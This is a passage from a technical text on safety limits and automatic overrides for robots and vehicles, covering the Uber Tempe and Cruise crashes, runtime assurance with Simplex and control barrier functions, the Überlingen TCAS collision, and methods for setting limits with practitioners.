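In this example, padding helps far more than a lighter arm, because the body part moves away from either arm. If the body part cannot move away, the permitted speed falls by more than 40 per cent at the same force limit. The lower force limit for clamping would reduce the speed further.

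A speed limit covers the moment of contact, but the envelope must also define what the robot does next. An arm that stops and holds its position may keep a hand pinned against the table. If the power goes off and the brakes lock, the hand stays trapped unless a colleague knows how to release them. Suitable responses are to back off along the path the arm came by or to let the joints go slack, provided the arm is not holding something heavy above the person.

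### Uber in Tempe: braking limits that left almost no braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with a test operator behind the wheel to intervene in emergencies. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

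| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2–2.5 s | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each switch discards the record of her movement |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around an object partly in the lane |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts that she will be fully in the car's path, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
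| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

If the car needed more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or 5 m/s³ of jerk to avoid a collision, the software treated the situation as an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but received no signal that it had begun.

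After the second had passed, the car braked up to its limits only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alarm and slowed gradually. It did not use its maximum permitted braking just to make an impact less severe, so its automatic response was weaker when braking could no longer prevent the collision.

Uber told NTSB that it introduced the suppression because of false alarms. A system still in development often detects hazards that are not there, and a car that brakes hard for each one endangers the people behind it. NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable. It objected to combining this with a rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash, which left only the operator to respond.

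The jerk limit did more harm than the deceleration limit. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. The following estimates assume that it started braking at that moment, from 43 mph (70 km/h), with no brake delay.

| Rule | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | – | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
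| No suppression, jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 40 m | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| No suppression, jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 30 m | 23 mph (37 km/h) |

Removing the suppression alone would have made little difference, because the car would still have been building up braking force when it reached the woman. With the higher jerk limit, the collision would have had about a third of the energy, and she would have had another quarter of a second to walk clear.

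Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. In theory, this is just enough to stop in 22 metres, but brakes take time to act. In NTSB's braking tests, the last moment at which a driver could have prevented the collision was about two seconds before impact. Earlier recognition would therefore have given the woman the best chance, and the envelope then kept the car from using most of the time left after its late recognition.

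The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which had its own set of limits, but Uber switched it off during automated driving so that its radar and Uber's would not interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When the British organisation Thatcham Research reconstructed the crash on a closed track, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

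The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its operators. Even an attentive operator would have had difficulty if she had relied on the suppression period, since drivers in the takeover experiments usually took longer than one second, even with a signal.

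When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Volvo's system stayed on, with rules for whether it or Uber's system had priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests the original limits were stricter than necessary, but the evidence is weak because the cars now drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop and the software had improved.

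### Cruise in San Francisco: the right manoeuvre in the wrong state

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), a quarter of a second after it began to brake. One of its front wheels ran over her, and the robotaxi stopped with her underneath.

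The vehicle stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The manoeuvre was part of the car's design, which called for it to leave the flow of traffic and reach a minimal risk condition after certain collisions. A technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent, released by Cruise (2024), traces the movement to two mistakes. First, the collision software wrongly inferred a side impact, for which the programmed response was to stop in the outermost lane. A correct diagnosis would have led to an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is. Second, the car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software treated the position as unacceptable and the car drove on.

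The envelope thus contained the right response, but the car selected the wrong one because it misjudged its state. Both mistakes were of ordinary kinds, since a car's sensors work poorly close to the bodywork and underneath it, and maps contain errors. A wide-angle camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

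The car stopped because the woman's body was holding it back. About two seconds after the car set off, this resistance made one wheel spin. Two seconds later, the mismatch between the wheels put the car into a degraded mode, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first impact. Without the mismatch, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis by a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University.

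Koopman argues that the car should have waited. Its remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet. Koopman thinks no vehicle should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone underneath. He adds that the term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because the SAE definition doesn't require the risk to be the lowest available.

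There is a case for moving, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause a second crash, as the stopped Honda in San Antonio did. San Francisco had also heavily criticised Cruise for robotaxis that stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Koopman suspects this pressure influenced the design.

One of the two errors does far more harm than the other, though. Suppose dragging a trapped person is 100,000 times as harmful as blocking a city lane until an assistant has looked at the cameras. The car should then move only if the probability that someone is trapped is below 1 in 100,000. The robotaxi had just braked for an object that its software presumed might be a person, so it could not be nearly that certain that nobody was trapped. On a dark motorway, where waiting is likely to kill someone, the threshold would be higher and moving would be easier to justify.

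Tighter limits could also have reduced the harm if the car had still chosen the wrong manoeuvre. Waymo's incident team can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph. At that speed, with a rule to stop at the first unexplained resistance, the Cruise car would have travelled less than 2 metres before the wheel slipped, assuming it slipped at the same moment. This would still have hurt her. A permitted manoeuvre needs limits on speed and distance even when engineers expect the car to use it only in safe conditions.

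### Narrow limits, wide limits and two tiers

With a narrow envelope, passengers and other road users can learn what the machine will do, and engineers can test it thoroughly. A machine with one permitted stop and ten relevant states needs ten kinds of test. With seven responses, each at five strengths, it would need 350, not counting tests of one response followed by another. A narrow envelope also limits the damage when a sensor detects something that isn't there.

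Its disadvantage is that someone else has to deal with the emergencies it leaves out. In Tempe that was an operator who had not been told, and the same objection applies to any design that limits the automation and assumes a person will handle the rest. Before narrowing an envelope, engineers should check that this person has the time and the means to respond.

Wide limits leave room for unusual situations, but they also let a mistaken machine do more harm. Cruise's robotaxi was allowed to drive on for many metres after hitting someone, while Uber's car was prevented from braking hard for a person in front of it. Both companies would have done better with wide limits on braking and narrow limits on moving off, so designers need to decide how wide the limits on each response should be in each state.

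A common approach is a two-tier envelope, with normal limits that apply most of the time and keep the machine smooth and predictable, and emergency limits that apply only when no normal response will prevent the harm. UN Regulation No. 157 makes a similar distinction between ordinary driving and emergency manoeuvres. The Cruise crash suggests adding a third set, stricter than either, for the period after a collision. For a city robotaxi, the limits might look like this, with 3 m/s² as an example value.

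| | Normal | Emergency | After a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins when | The car starts its journey | Normal limits cannot prevent the harm | Sensors register any impact |
| Braking | Up to 3 m/s² | As hard as the tyres allow | Brakes stay on |
| Steering | In lane, or a planned lane change | Out of the lane only into space that is clearly empty | None |
| Moving off | When the way is clear | When the hazard has passed | After a person has checked around and under the car |

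The emergency column should permit braking even when it cannot prevent a collision, since a slower impact is less likely to kill. It also needs limits, because a swerve onto the pavement may avoid the obstacle but hit someone who was previously in no danger.

The main difficulty is deciding when the car should switch from its normal limits to its emergency limits. If it switches too readily, it brakes hard for shadows and the normal limits no longer protect anyone. If the software has to be certain first, it may use up the intervention window while checking. The car can avoid part of this conflict by braking within its normal limits during the check. If Uber's car had braked at 3 m/s² during its one second of suppression and at 7 m/s² afterwards, it would have reached the woman at about 32 mph (51 km/h) instead of 39 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. Had the alarm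 been false, the car would have lost about 7 mph (11 km/h), and an attentive driver behind it could have slowed down too.

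## When the override must be automatic

Uber's test car suppressed braking for one second, which left its operator with a task that only an automatic function could have performed in time. Engineers can avoid this mistake by comparing the intervention window with the time a person needs to respond, then deciding whether a person or an automatic function should perform each override.

### The assignment rule

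If a high percentile of the time people need is longer than the window, the override has to be automatic. The person then keeps only the slower decisions, such as whether the machine may carry on afterwards. With t_p for the time within which a share p of people respond and W for the window, the override is automatic if

t_p > W

Of the drivers who had been reading, 95 per cent would respond within 7.0 seconds. The table compares events involving contact, balance and collision with one event that a car can foresee.

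| Event | Window | Override |
|---|---|---|
| An arm moving at 0.5 m/s is 5 cm from a worker's hand | Under 0.1 s | Automatic |
| A balancing robot begins to tip over | Under 0.7 s | Automatic |
| An obstacle appears 150 m ahead of a car at 120 km/h | 0.3 s | Automatic |
| An obstacle appears 150 m ahead of a car at 90 km/h | 2.9 s | Automatic |
| A car is a minute from the end of its mapped motorway | Almost 60 s | Driver, with an automatic fallback |

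The car figures are based on braking at 4 m/s². The robot figure is based on modelling the robot as a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall. Once the pole is falling, its lean doubles about every quarter of a second, so it goes from 2 to 16 degrees in about 0.7 seconds. By then, taking a step may no longer stop the robot's fall.

The rule applies to each function separately, so one machine can have both kinds of override. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter on medical devices, uses the term "hybrid" for devices that let a person control some functions but not others. It gives robotic eye surgery as an example of a function without human control. The surgeon may know too little about the robot's state at the critical moment, so leaving them out of immediate control can be safer. People then oversee the robot continuously and periodically review patients' results. These reviews can lead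 to improvements in the robot, but they cannot stop a cut in progress.

Enough time alone does not make a human override reliable. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, human intervention also gives little protection when operators lack the information or authority to act.

The rule also does not show that an automatic override will work, because the sensors may detect the hazard too late even for the automation. In that case, the designer has to widen the window or keep the machine out of those conditions.

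### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

An automatic override should be more dependable than the controller it replaces. If that controller is a large neural network, engineers cannot check how it behaves in every situation. Runtime assurance lets it operate behind a filter that they can check. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe several designs, of which the Simplex architecture is the simplest to follow:

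1. The primary controller proposes a command. It may be a neural network or a person, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A monitor predicts the machine's state after this command.
3. If a simpler backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. If not, a switch blocks the command and gives control to the backup, which might brake to a standstill.
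5. The switch returns control to the primary controller when a release condition is met.

Simplex dates from the 1990s. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify in advance that the backup will keep the machine within a prescribed region of safe operation.

The monitor's response does not depend on why the primary controller issued a command. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the response is the same whether the cause is a software error, a bad camera image or a sleepy driver. Engineers can therefore retrain the neural network without verifying the filter again. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a controller that is already reasonably safe, not make up for a bad one.

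The release condition needs care because if the switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the primary controller may immediately repeat its mistake, and the brakes go on and off in quick succession. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the vehicle stopping or a person checking it.

The standards organisation ASTM International based F3269, its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, on the Simplex design. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second edition also allows filters that adjust commands instead of switching controllers.

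### The recoverable set

The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. The states from which the backup can succeed form the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 mph (160 km/h) towards a wall two feet (60 centimetres) away. It has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the set because no brakes can stop it in time.

For a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking a, the recoverable set contains every state in which

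h = d − v²/2a ≥ 0

Here h is the distance that would remain after a full stop. Dividing h by the speed gives the intervention window from the earlier car example, before any delays are subtracted. The window is therefore the time until the machine leaves the recoverable set if it continues as before.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 25 metres to stop. Its monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds.

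| Distance now | Distance at the next check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 29.5 m | 27.5 m | Continue |
| 27.5 m | 25.5 m | Continue |
| 25.5 m | 23.5 m | Brake now |

At 25.5 metres from the obstacle, the car can still stop in time, but by the next check it would be too late. The backup therefore brakes immediately, and the car stops half a metre short of it. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to act that much earlier.

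Most machines are too complicated for such a short formula. Engineers can instead calculate a region of recoverable states in advance, which makes each check fast. But they usually have to leave out many states from which the machine could recover, so the backup intervenes earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the amount of computation and caution.

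Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every check. The simulation has to end in a state the machine can maintain, such as a car at rest in a safe place or an aircraft flying in a circle. This approach adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but it needs more computing power, and its forecast becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

Some harms are hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses the example of a robot arm that may spill the contents of a bag. A learned model predicts the results of the arm's movements, and the filter looks for states from which a spill is unavoidable and overrides the controller before the robot reaches them. This extends runtime assurance to more kinds of harm, but the boundary of those states is approximated using a learned model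 and is harder to verify than a stopping distance.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches from one controller to another all at once. A control barrier function allows a more gradual override. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The positive constant α determines how quickly the machine may approach the boundary. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly, but the limit tightens as h shrinks, until h reaches zero on the boundary and may not fall at all. If the primary controller's command would break this condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does not.

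For the car, h is again d − v²/2a. If u is the acceleration, with negative values for braking, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

The table uses a speed of 20 m/s, maximum braking of 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | h | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | Acceleration up to 8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | Constant speed or braking |
| 35 m | 10 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or more |
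| 25 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

If the driver is already braking at 5 m/s² when the car is 35 metres away, the filter does nothing. If the driver is holding a constant speed, the filter brakes at 4 m/s².

α affects how early and how suddenly the filter intervenes. With α = 1, a car at constant speed starts to brake 20 metres before the last possible point, and the braking builds up to about 6 m/s² over two seconds. With α = 10, the car keeps its speed until 2 metres before that point, then its braking has to reach about 7.6 m/s² within 0.3 seconds. That exceeds the 20 m/s³ jerk limit Uber adopted after the Tempe crash, so an engineer with this limit would need a lower α or an extra margin.

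### What the guarantees assume

Both methods can come with a proof that the machine never leaves the recoverable set. The proof holds only if the machine starts inside the set, its sensors measure its state correctly, and its brakes and motors perform as the engineers' model predicts.

Snow can break the last of these conditions. If the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A monitor set for a dry road triggers braking only 25 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 17 m/s (62 km/h). If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the car is already outside the set and the proof no longer applies, but the backup should still brake to soften the impact.

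The Simplex proof also requires the backup to succeed from every state in the set. A monitor that simulates manoeuvres can relax this requirement by storing the last manoeuvre that passed its check. If the backup cannot find a new one, the machine carries out the stored one.

A barrier function guarantees safety only if the machine can always carry out a command that satisfies the inequality. Suppose an engineer sets a car's barrier function to its distance from an obstacle, h = d, with α = 1, and leaves out the stopping distance. The condition then becomes v ≤ d, which permits 20 m/s until the obstacle is 20 metres away. At that point, the car would have to slow at 20 m/s², far more than its brakes can manage.

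Accurate sensing is often the hardest condition to meet. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters given the exact state of a simulated scene with filters that use camera images, on the same 50 scenes for each task. The filters with exact information were more reliable. The image-based filters also reduced collisions, but the collision rate remained high in two tasks, grabbing and wiping.

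A faulty sensor can also make the override dangerous, as it did with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. Hobbs and colleagues describe a separate failure monitor that stops an override from acting on missing, outdated or implausible data. Blocking the override removes its protection, so the designer has to decide what the machine does next, such as slowing down or ending the journey.

### Braking too early or too late

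The recoverable set determines the last moment at which the automation can brake in time, but a driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle at that point. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It must start braking 20/(2 × 8) = 1.25 seconds before impact. Moving 2 metres to the side at 5 m/s² takes √(2 × 2/5) = 0.89 seconds, so steering can start later.

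If the automation brakes at 1.25 seconds, it prevents the collision but also interrupts drivers who were about to steer past the obstacle (nuisance interventions). If it waits until 0.89 seconds, it no longer interrupts anyone who could have steered clear, but the car is only 17.9 metres away and still hits the obstacle at about 10.7 m/s (38 km/h). Braking this late still removes about 70 per cent of the collision's energy, which may save a life.

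The conflict depends on speed because the time needed for braking grows with speed and the time for the sidestep does not.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Impact speed if braking waits until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.63 s | 0.89 s | No impact |
| 20 m/s | 1.25 s | 0.89 s | 10.7 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 1.88 s | 0.89 s | 21.7 m/s |

Below about 14 m/s (50 km/h), the automation can delay braking until the driver can no longer steer away, and still stop in time. On a motorway, it has to either brake while the driver can still steer away or brake too late to prevent a severe impact.

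The calculation makes steering look easier than it is. After the sidestep, the car is still moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s and needs room to straighten. There may also be a vehicle in the next lane. At 20 m/s, if a realistic manoeuvre takes 1.25 seconds, both deadlines fall at the same moment and there is no conflict.

Mild early braking, which would have slowed Uber's car during its suppression period, also eases this conflict. If the car at 20 m/s starts braking at 3 m/s² from 40 metres away, then brakes fully when it is too late to steer around the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) instead of 10.7 m/s. A driver who was about to steer around the obstacle notices the mild braking but can still do so.

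False alarms are a separate cause of nuisance interventions. If a car meets 100,000 harmless situations for every real emergency, a monitor that mistakes 0.1 per cent of them for emergencies will brake needlessly 100 times for each real one. The acceptable rate depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift door can have many false alarms, because people can take the stairs, but it must not miss a person in the doorway.

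Unfamiliar surroundings are a poor reason to intervene when a robot has a learned controller. *EqC* (2026) argues that standard novelty detectors, which react to anything unlike the training data, cause people to take over from robots that are coping well. These detectors may also miss failures in familiar surroundings, such as when an object slips from the robot's grip.

### Experiments with learned controllers

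Two experiments tested filters on robot arms controlled by neural networks. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a barrier function to π0.5, the robot model whose reaction times appeared earlier. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) used a filter that slows or stops the arm but never moves it off its intended path.

| | Hu and colleagues | Römer and colleagues |
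|---|---|---|
| Task | Simulated arm moves objects among stationary obstacles | Real arm sorts blocks beside a person, takes blocks from a hand, or feeds a dummy |
| Attempts | 1,600 | 30 per task and controller |
| Violations without the filter | Collisions in 83% of attempts | Unsafe 56% of the time |
| Violations with the filter | Collisions in 31% of attempts | None |
| Task success without the filter | 58% | 79% |
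| Task success with the filter | 68% | 80% |
| Added calculation per step | 0.36 ms | 0.20 ms |

The figures for violations are not comparable. In the tests with the real arm, "unsafe" means that the arm and a person could have collided before the arm stopped, or with too much energy where contact was allowed, whether or not they did. Thirty attempts without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about one in ten, so the case for this filter rests mainly on its proof, which assumes limits on people's speed and acceleration and on the errors in measuring their position.

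Hu and colleagues also prove that the robot's gripper cannot hit the obstacle, provided the system identifies the obstacle and encloses its whole shape. Many of the remaining collisions happened because the system chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. The filter considers only one obstacle and protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. The added 0.36 milliseconds is very unlikely to include the time taken by the large vision-language model that picks out the obstacle, so a moving person would be a harder test.

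Task success rose on average because the arm no longer knocked objects over and blocked its own way. In the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54 to 46 per cent. After avoiding an obstacle, the arm sometimes ended up in positions that were rare in its training data and failed to recover.

Römer and colleagues found the same problem when they compared their filter with a barrier function. Beside a moving person, the arm completed 80 per cent of its sorting tasks with their filter and 43 per cent with the barrier function, which often pushed it into unfamiliar positions. The choice of filter depends partly on the hazard. Waiting on the path works well when a person will soon move away. If a stationary object such as a milk carton blocks the path, the arm will never finish by waiting and needs a detour, which a barrier function can provide.

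A monitor that only raises an alarm must do so while a response can still help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this in simulation. They saved a robot's state many times during each attempt, restarted the robot from those states more than 128,000 times, and measured whether it could still complete its task.

Of 66 failed attempts by the robot model OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a point from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also perform a scripted recovery, in which it paused, put down any object and drew back. The allowed response therefore affected whether there was any time to intervene. In these 34 attempts, the last useful moment to intervene typically came at step 64 of 220. A simple monitor for lack of progress detected 88 per cent of failures, but on average not until step 133.

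The same experiment shows that false alarms can waste more time than a monitor saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that each alarm makes the robot stop, reset and try again, and that a typical successful attempt takes a tenth as long as a reset. Stopping a failing attempt immediately then saves at most about 0.23 times the length of a reset, while a false alarm adds a full reset and another attempt. With two robot models that failed in 11 to 14 per cent of attempts, even a monitor that caught every failure would save time overall only if it kept false alarms below 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful attempts. The lack-of-progress monitor had a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent, so the robots would have done better without it.

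This result applies to wasted time, because every failure in the experiment was a task the robot did not finish. If a failure could injure someone, preventing it would be worth far more and would justify many more false alarms. The late alarms would still be a problem, since an injury is usually harder to undo than a dropped block.

### When a person and the automation disagree

Assigning an override to the automation does not stop people from acting at the same time. After a mid-air collision in 2002, aviation authorities had to settle which takes priority when the two conflict.

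Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS issues an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. TCAS selects the manoeuvre, but on most aircraft the pilots must fly it, so the warning must come early enough to allow for their reaction time.

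On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

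The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS would have sent the aircraft in opposite directions, and the controller had told only the Tupolev to descend. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and the international rules at the time did not clearly establish which had priority. A similar conflict had almost made two Japan Airlines aircraft collide in January 2001.

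The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, then clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over. A later version of TCAS can reverse its instructions if one aircraft is not following them.

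Giving priority to the automation makes sense here because only the two TCAS units coordinate their responses, and the controller may not know what those responses are. It makes less sense when the person has information that the automation lacks. A driver who accelerates off a level crossing may have seen a train that the car's sensors missed, so the driver must be able to cancel automatic braking. Fighter pilots can likewise interrupt their aircraft's automatic ground-avoidance system. There is less reason to give a remote driver priority in an emergency because of the network delay.

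The person's veto also has to last. On the 737 MAX, MCAS kept undoing the pilots' trim corrections. A deliberate action by the person should therefore disable an automatic function until they turn it back on, unless the designers have shown that disabling it would be more dangerous. An accidental knock against the pedal or wheel should not count as a veto.

Two automatic overrides can conflict in the same way. An aircraft close to the ground may need to descend to avoid another aircraft and climb to avoid the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe an integrated system that looks for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it is expensive to develop. Separate systems, with a switch that deals with the most critical danger first, are easier to verify and replace. However, they might make an aircraft climb away from the ground into forbidden airspace, when an integrated system could have avoided both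 by turning the aircraft as it climbed.

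## Setting the limits with the people who do the work

An engineer can calculate the last moment a car must brake, but not whether its driver would welcome braking half a second earlier or find it a nuisance. That depends on what the driver was about to do. So engineers need to set some limits together with practitioners, the people who do or supervise the work.

### What practitioners know and what they misjudge

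Practitioners often notice trouble before a sensor detects it. A bus driver sees a child on the pavement wave to a friend across the road, and slows down before the child moves. If a designer can give the machine the same cue, the intervention window starts earlier. Practitioners also know ways to recover that aren't in any procedure. For example, a nurse may push a stalled delivery robot into an empty bay, but can't if the designers make the robot lock its wheels whenever it stops.

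The people who do the work are also the best source on which interruptions are dangerous. A fighter pilot firing at a ground target dives towards it on purpose. A monitor that uses only the aircraft's position and speed may not distinguish this dive from that of a pilot who has lost consciousness.

Practitioners are less reliable when they estimate their own reaction times. Someone estimating how quickly they would press a stop button may imagine standing next to it and expecting to need it. Practitioners also have little basis for judging events they have never experienced.

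Experience does not necessarily stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that neither total nor recent flying experience affected the rate of these crashes, and that extra training did not prevent them. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) reports, from interviews with test pilots, that some decision makers still believed that good pilots do not crash.

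Engineers should therefore ask practitioners what they notice, how they recover and which interruptions they cannot accept. They should measure reaction times wherever possible.

### Hazard workshops and agreement among raters

In a hazard workshop, engineers and practitioners rate how controllable each hazard is, for example with the classes C0 to C3 from ISO 26262. A careful workshop has four steps:

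1. The facilitator describes a specific scene, including the speed, the distance, the visibility and what the person in control is doing.
2. Each participant writes down a rating and a reason before anyone speaks.
3. The facilitator shows all the ratings and asks the people with the highest and lowest to explain theirs.
4. Everyone rates the hazard again, and the facilitator records any remaining disagreement.

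The silent first round matters because a junior nurse is unlikely to contradict a senior surgeon who has already given an opinion. Averaging the ratings at the end would hide the disagreement. If half the group chooses C1 and half chooses C3, the average is C2, which nobody chose.

Raters can also appear to agree more than they do. Suppose two engineers rate 20 hazards. Each puts 14 in C3 and 6 in C2, and they give the same rating to 14 of the 20. That is 70 per cent agreement, but two people who assigned the same numbers of ratings at random would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

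κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two engineers agree rather weakly. If the class determines the safety level of a braking system, that level depends heavily on who assigned the class.

To improve agreement among functional safety experts, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues gave them rules that tied severity and controllability ratings to measurable parameters (*Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA) of automated automotive systems*, 2017). They reported more reliable ratings, and revised the rules after hearing the experts' comments. Such rules help because two people who both read "difficult to control" may imagine different speeds and distances.

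Agreement does not make a rating correct. Boeing's engineers could all have agreed, with a perfect kappa, that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within 4 seconds, and still have been wrong. If a rule is wrong, everyone who follows it makes the same mistake. A workshop is therefore a good way to find and sort hazards, but its ratings need checking against measured times.

### Interviews about near misses

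Interviews are better than workshops at uncovering cues and improvised recoveries. The interviewer asks a practitioner to describe one incident that nearly went wrong, then draws up a timeline with them. As they go back over each decision, the interviewer asks what the practitioner saw or heard, what else they could have done, and what a beginner would have missed.

People remember the order of events better than their duration, so a driver who recalls having "a second or two" may have had five. The interviewer should take times from a recording or the machine's log if one exists. Knowing how the incident ended also makes the early signs seem more obvious than they were. Accounts of near misses come from people who recovered, so a set of interviews may include many improvisations that worked and none of the identical ones that failed.

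### Estimates that include their own uncertainty

Engineers sometimes need a number before anyone can measure it. A single estimate, such as "about five seconds", does not show how far off it might be. It is better to ask for three values, called quantiles: one that the true figure has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to be above or below, and one that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

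Roger Cooke, a Dutch-based mathematician, developed a method that also tests how good each person is at this:

1. The analyst chooses about ten calibration questions with answers that the analyst knows and the participants do not. For hospital staff, these could be measured times from emergency drills on other wards.
2. Each participant gives the three quantiles for every calibration question and for the questions of real interest.
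3. The analyst counts how often the true answers fall below, between and above the quantiles.
4. Participants with better scores get more weight in the combined estimate.

A well-calibrated participant should have about 5 per cent of the true answers below the lowest quantile, 45 per cent in each of the two middle ranges and 5 per cent above the highest. If N is the number of questions, s_i the actual share in each range and p_i the expected share, the analyst calculates

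2N · Σ s_i·ln(s_i/p_i)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would get a result at least this large by chance, taken from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows two invented nurses who each answered ten questions.

| True answers | First nurse | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest quantile | 1 | 0 |
| Between the lowest and the middle | 4 | 2 |
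| Between the middle and the highest | 4 | 3 |
| Above the highest quantile | 1 | 5 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0006 |

Half of the true times were longer than the second nurse thought at all likely. Her estimates are too optimistic and too narrow, so they would get almost no weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, but calibration matters much more, so nobody can earn a high weight with narrow ranges alone.

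The scores are only as reliable as the calibration questions. Someone who knows how long a drill takes may still misjudge a new robot, and ten questions are too few to distinguish two participants who are almost equally good. The method can also give nearly all the weight to one person, which is a concern if the others know about a different part of the work.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, relies on discussion instead of scores. Participants first write down their quantiles privately. A facilitator shows the resulting curves, and the group discusses why they differ. The group then agrees on one curve that an impartial observer might reasonably accept after hearing the discussion. The discussion brings out reasons that a score would miss, such as a locked door that only the night staff know about. But SHELF needs a skilled facilitator, because a confident senior colleague can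 pull the group towards a bad estimate.

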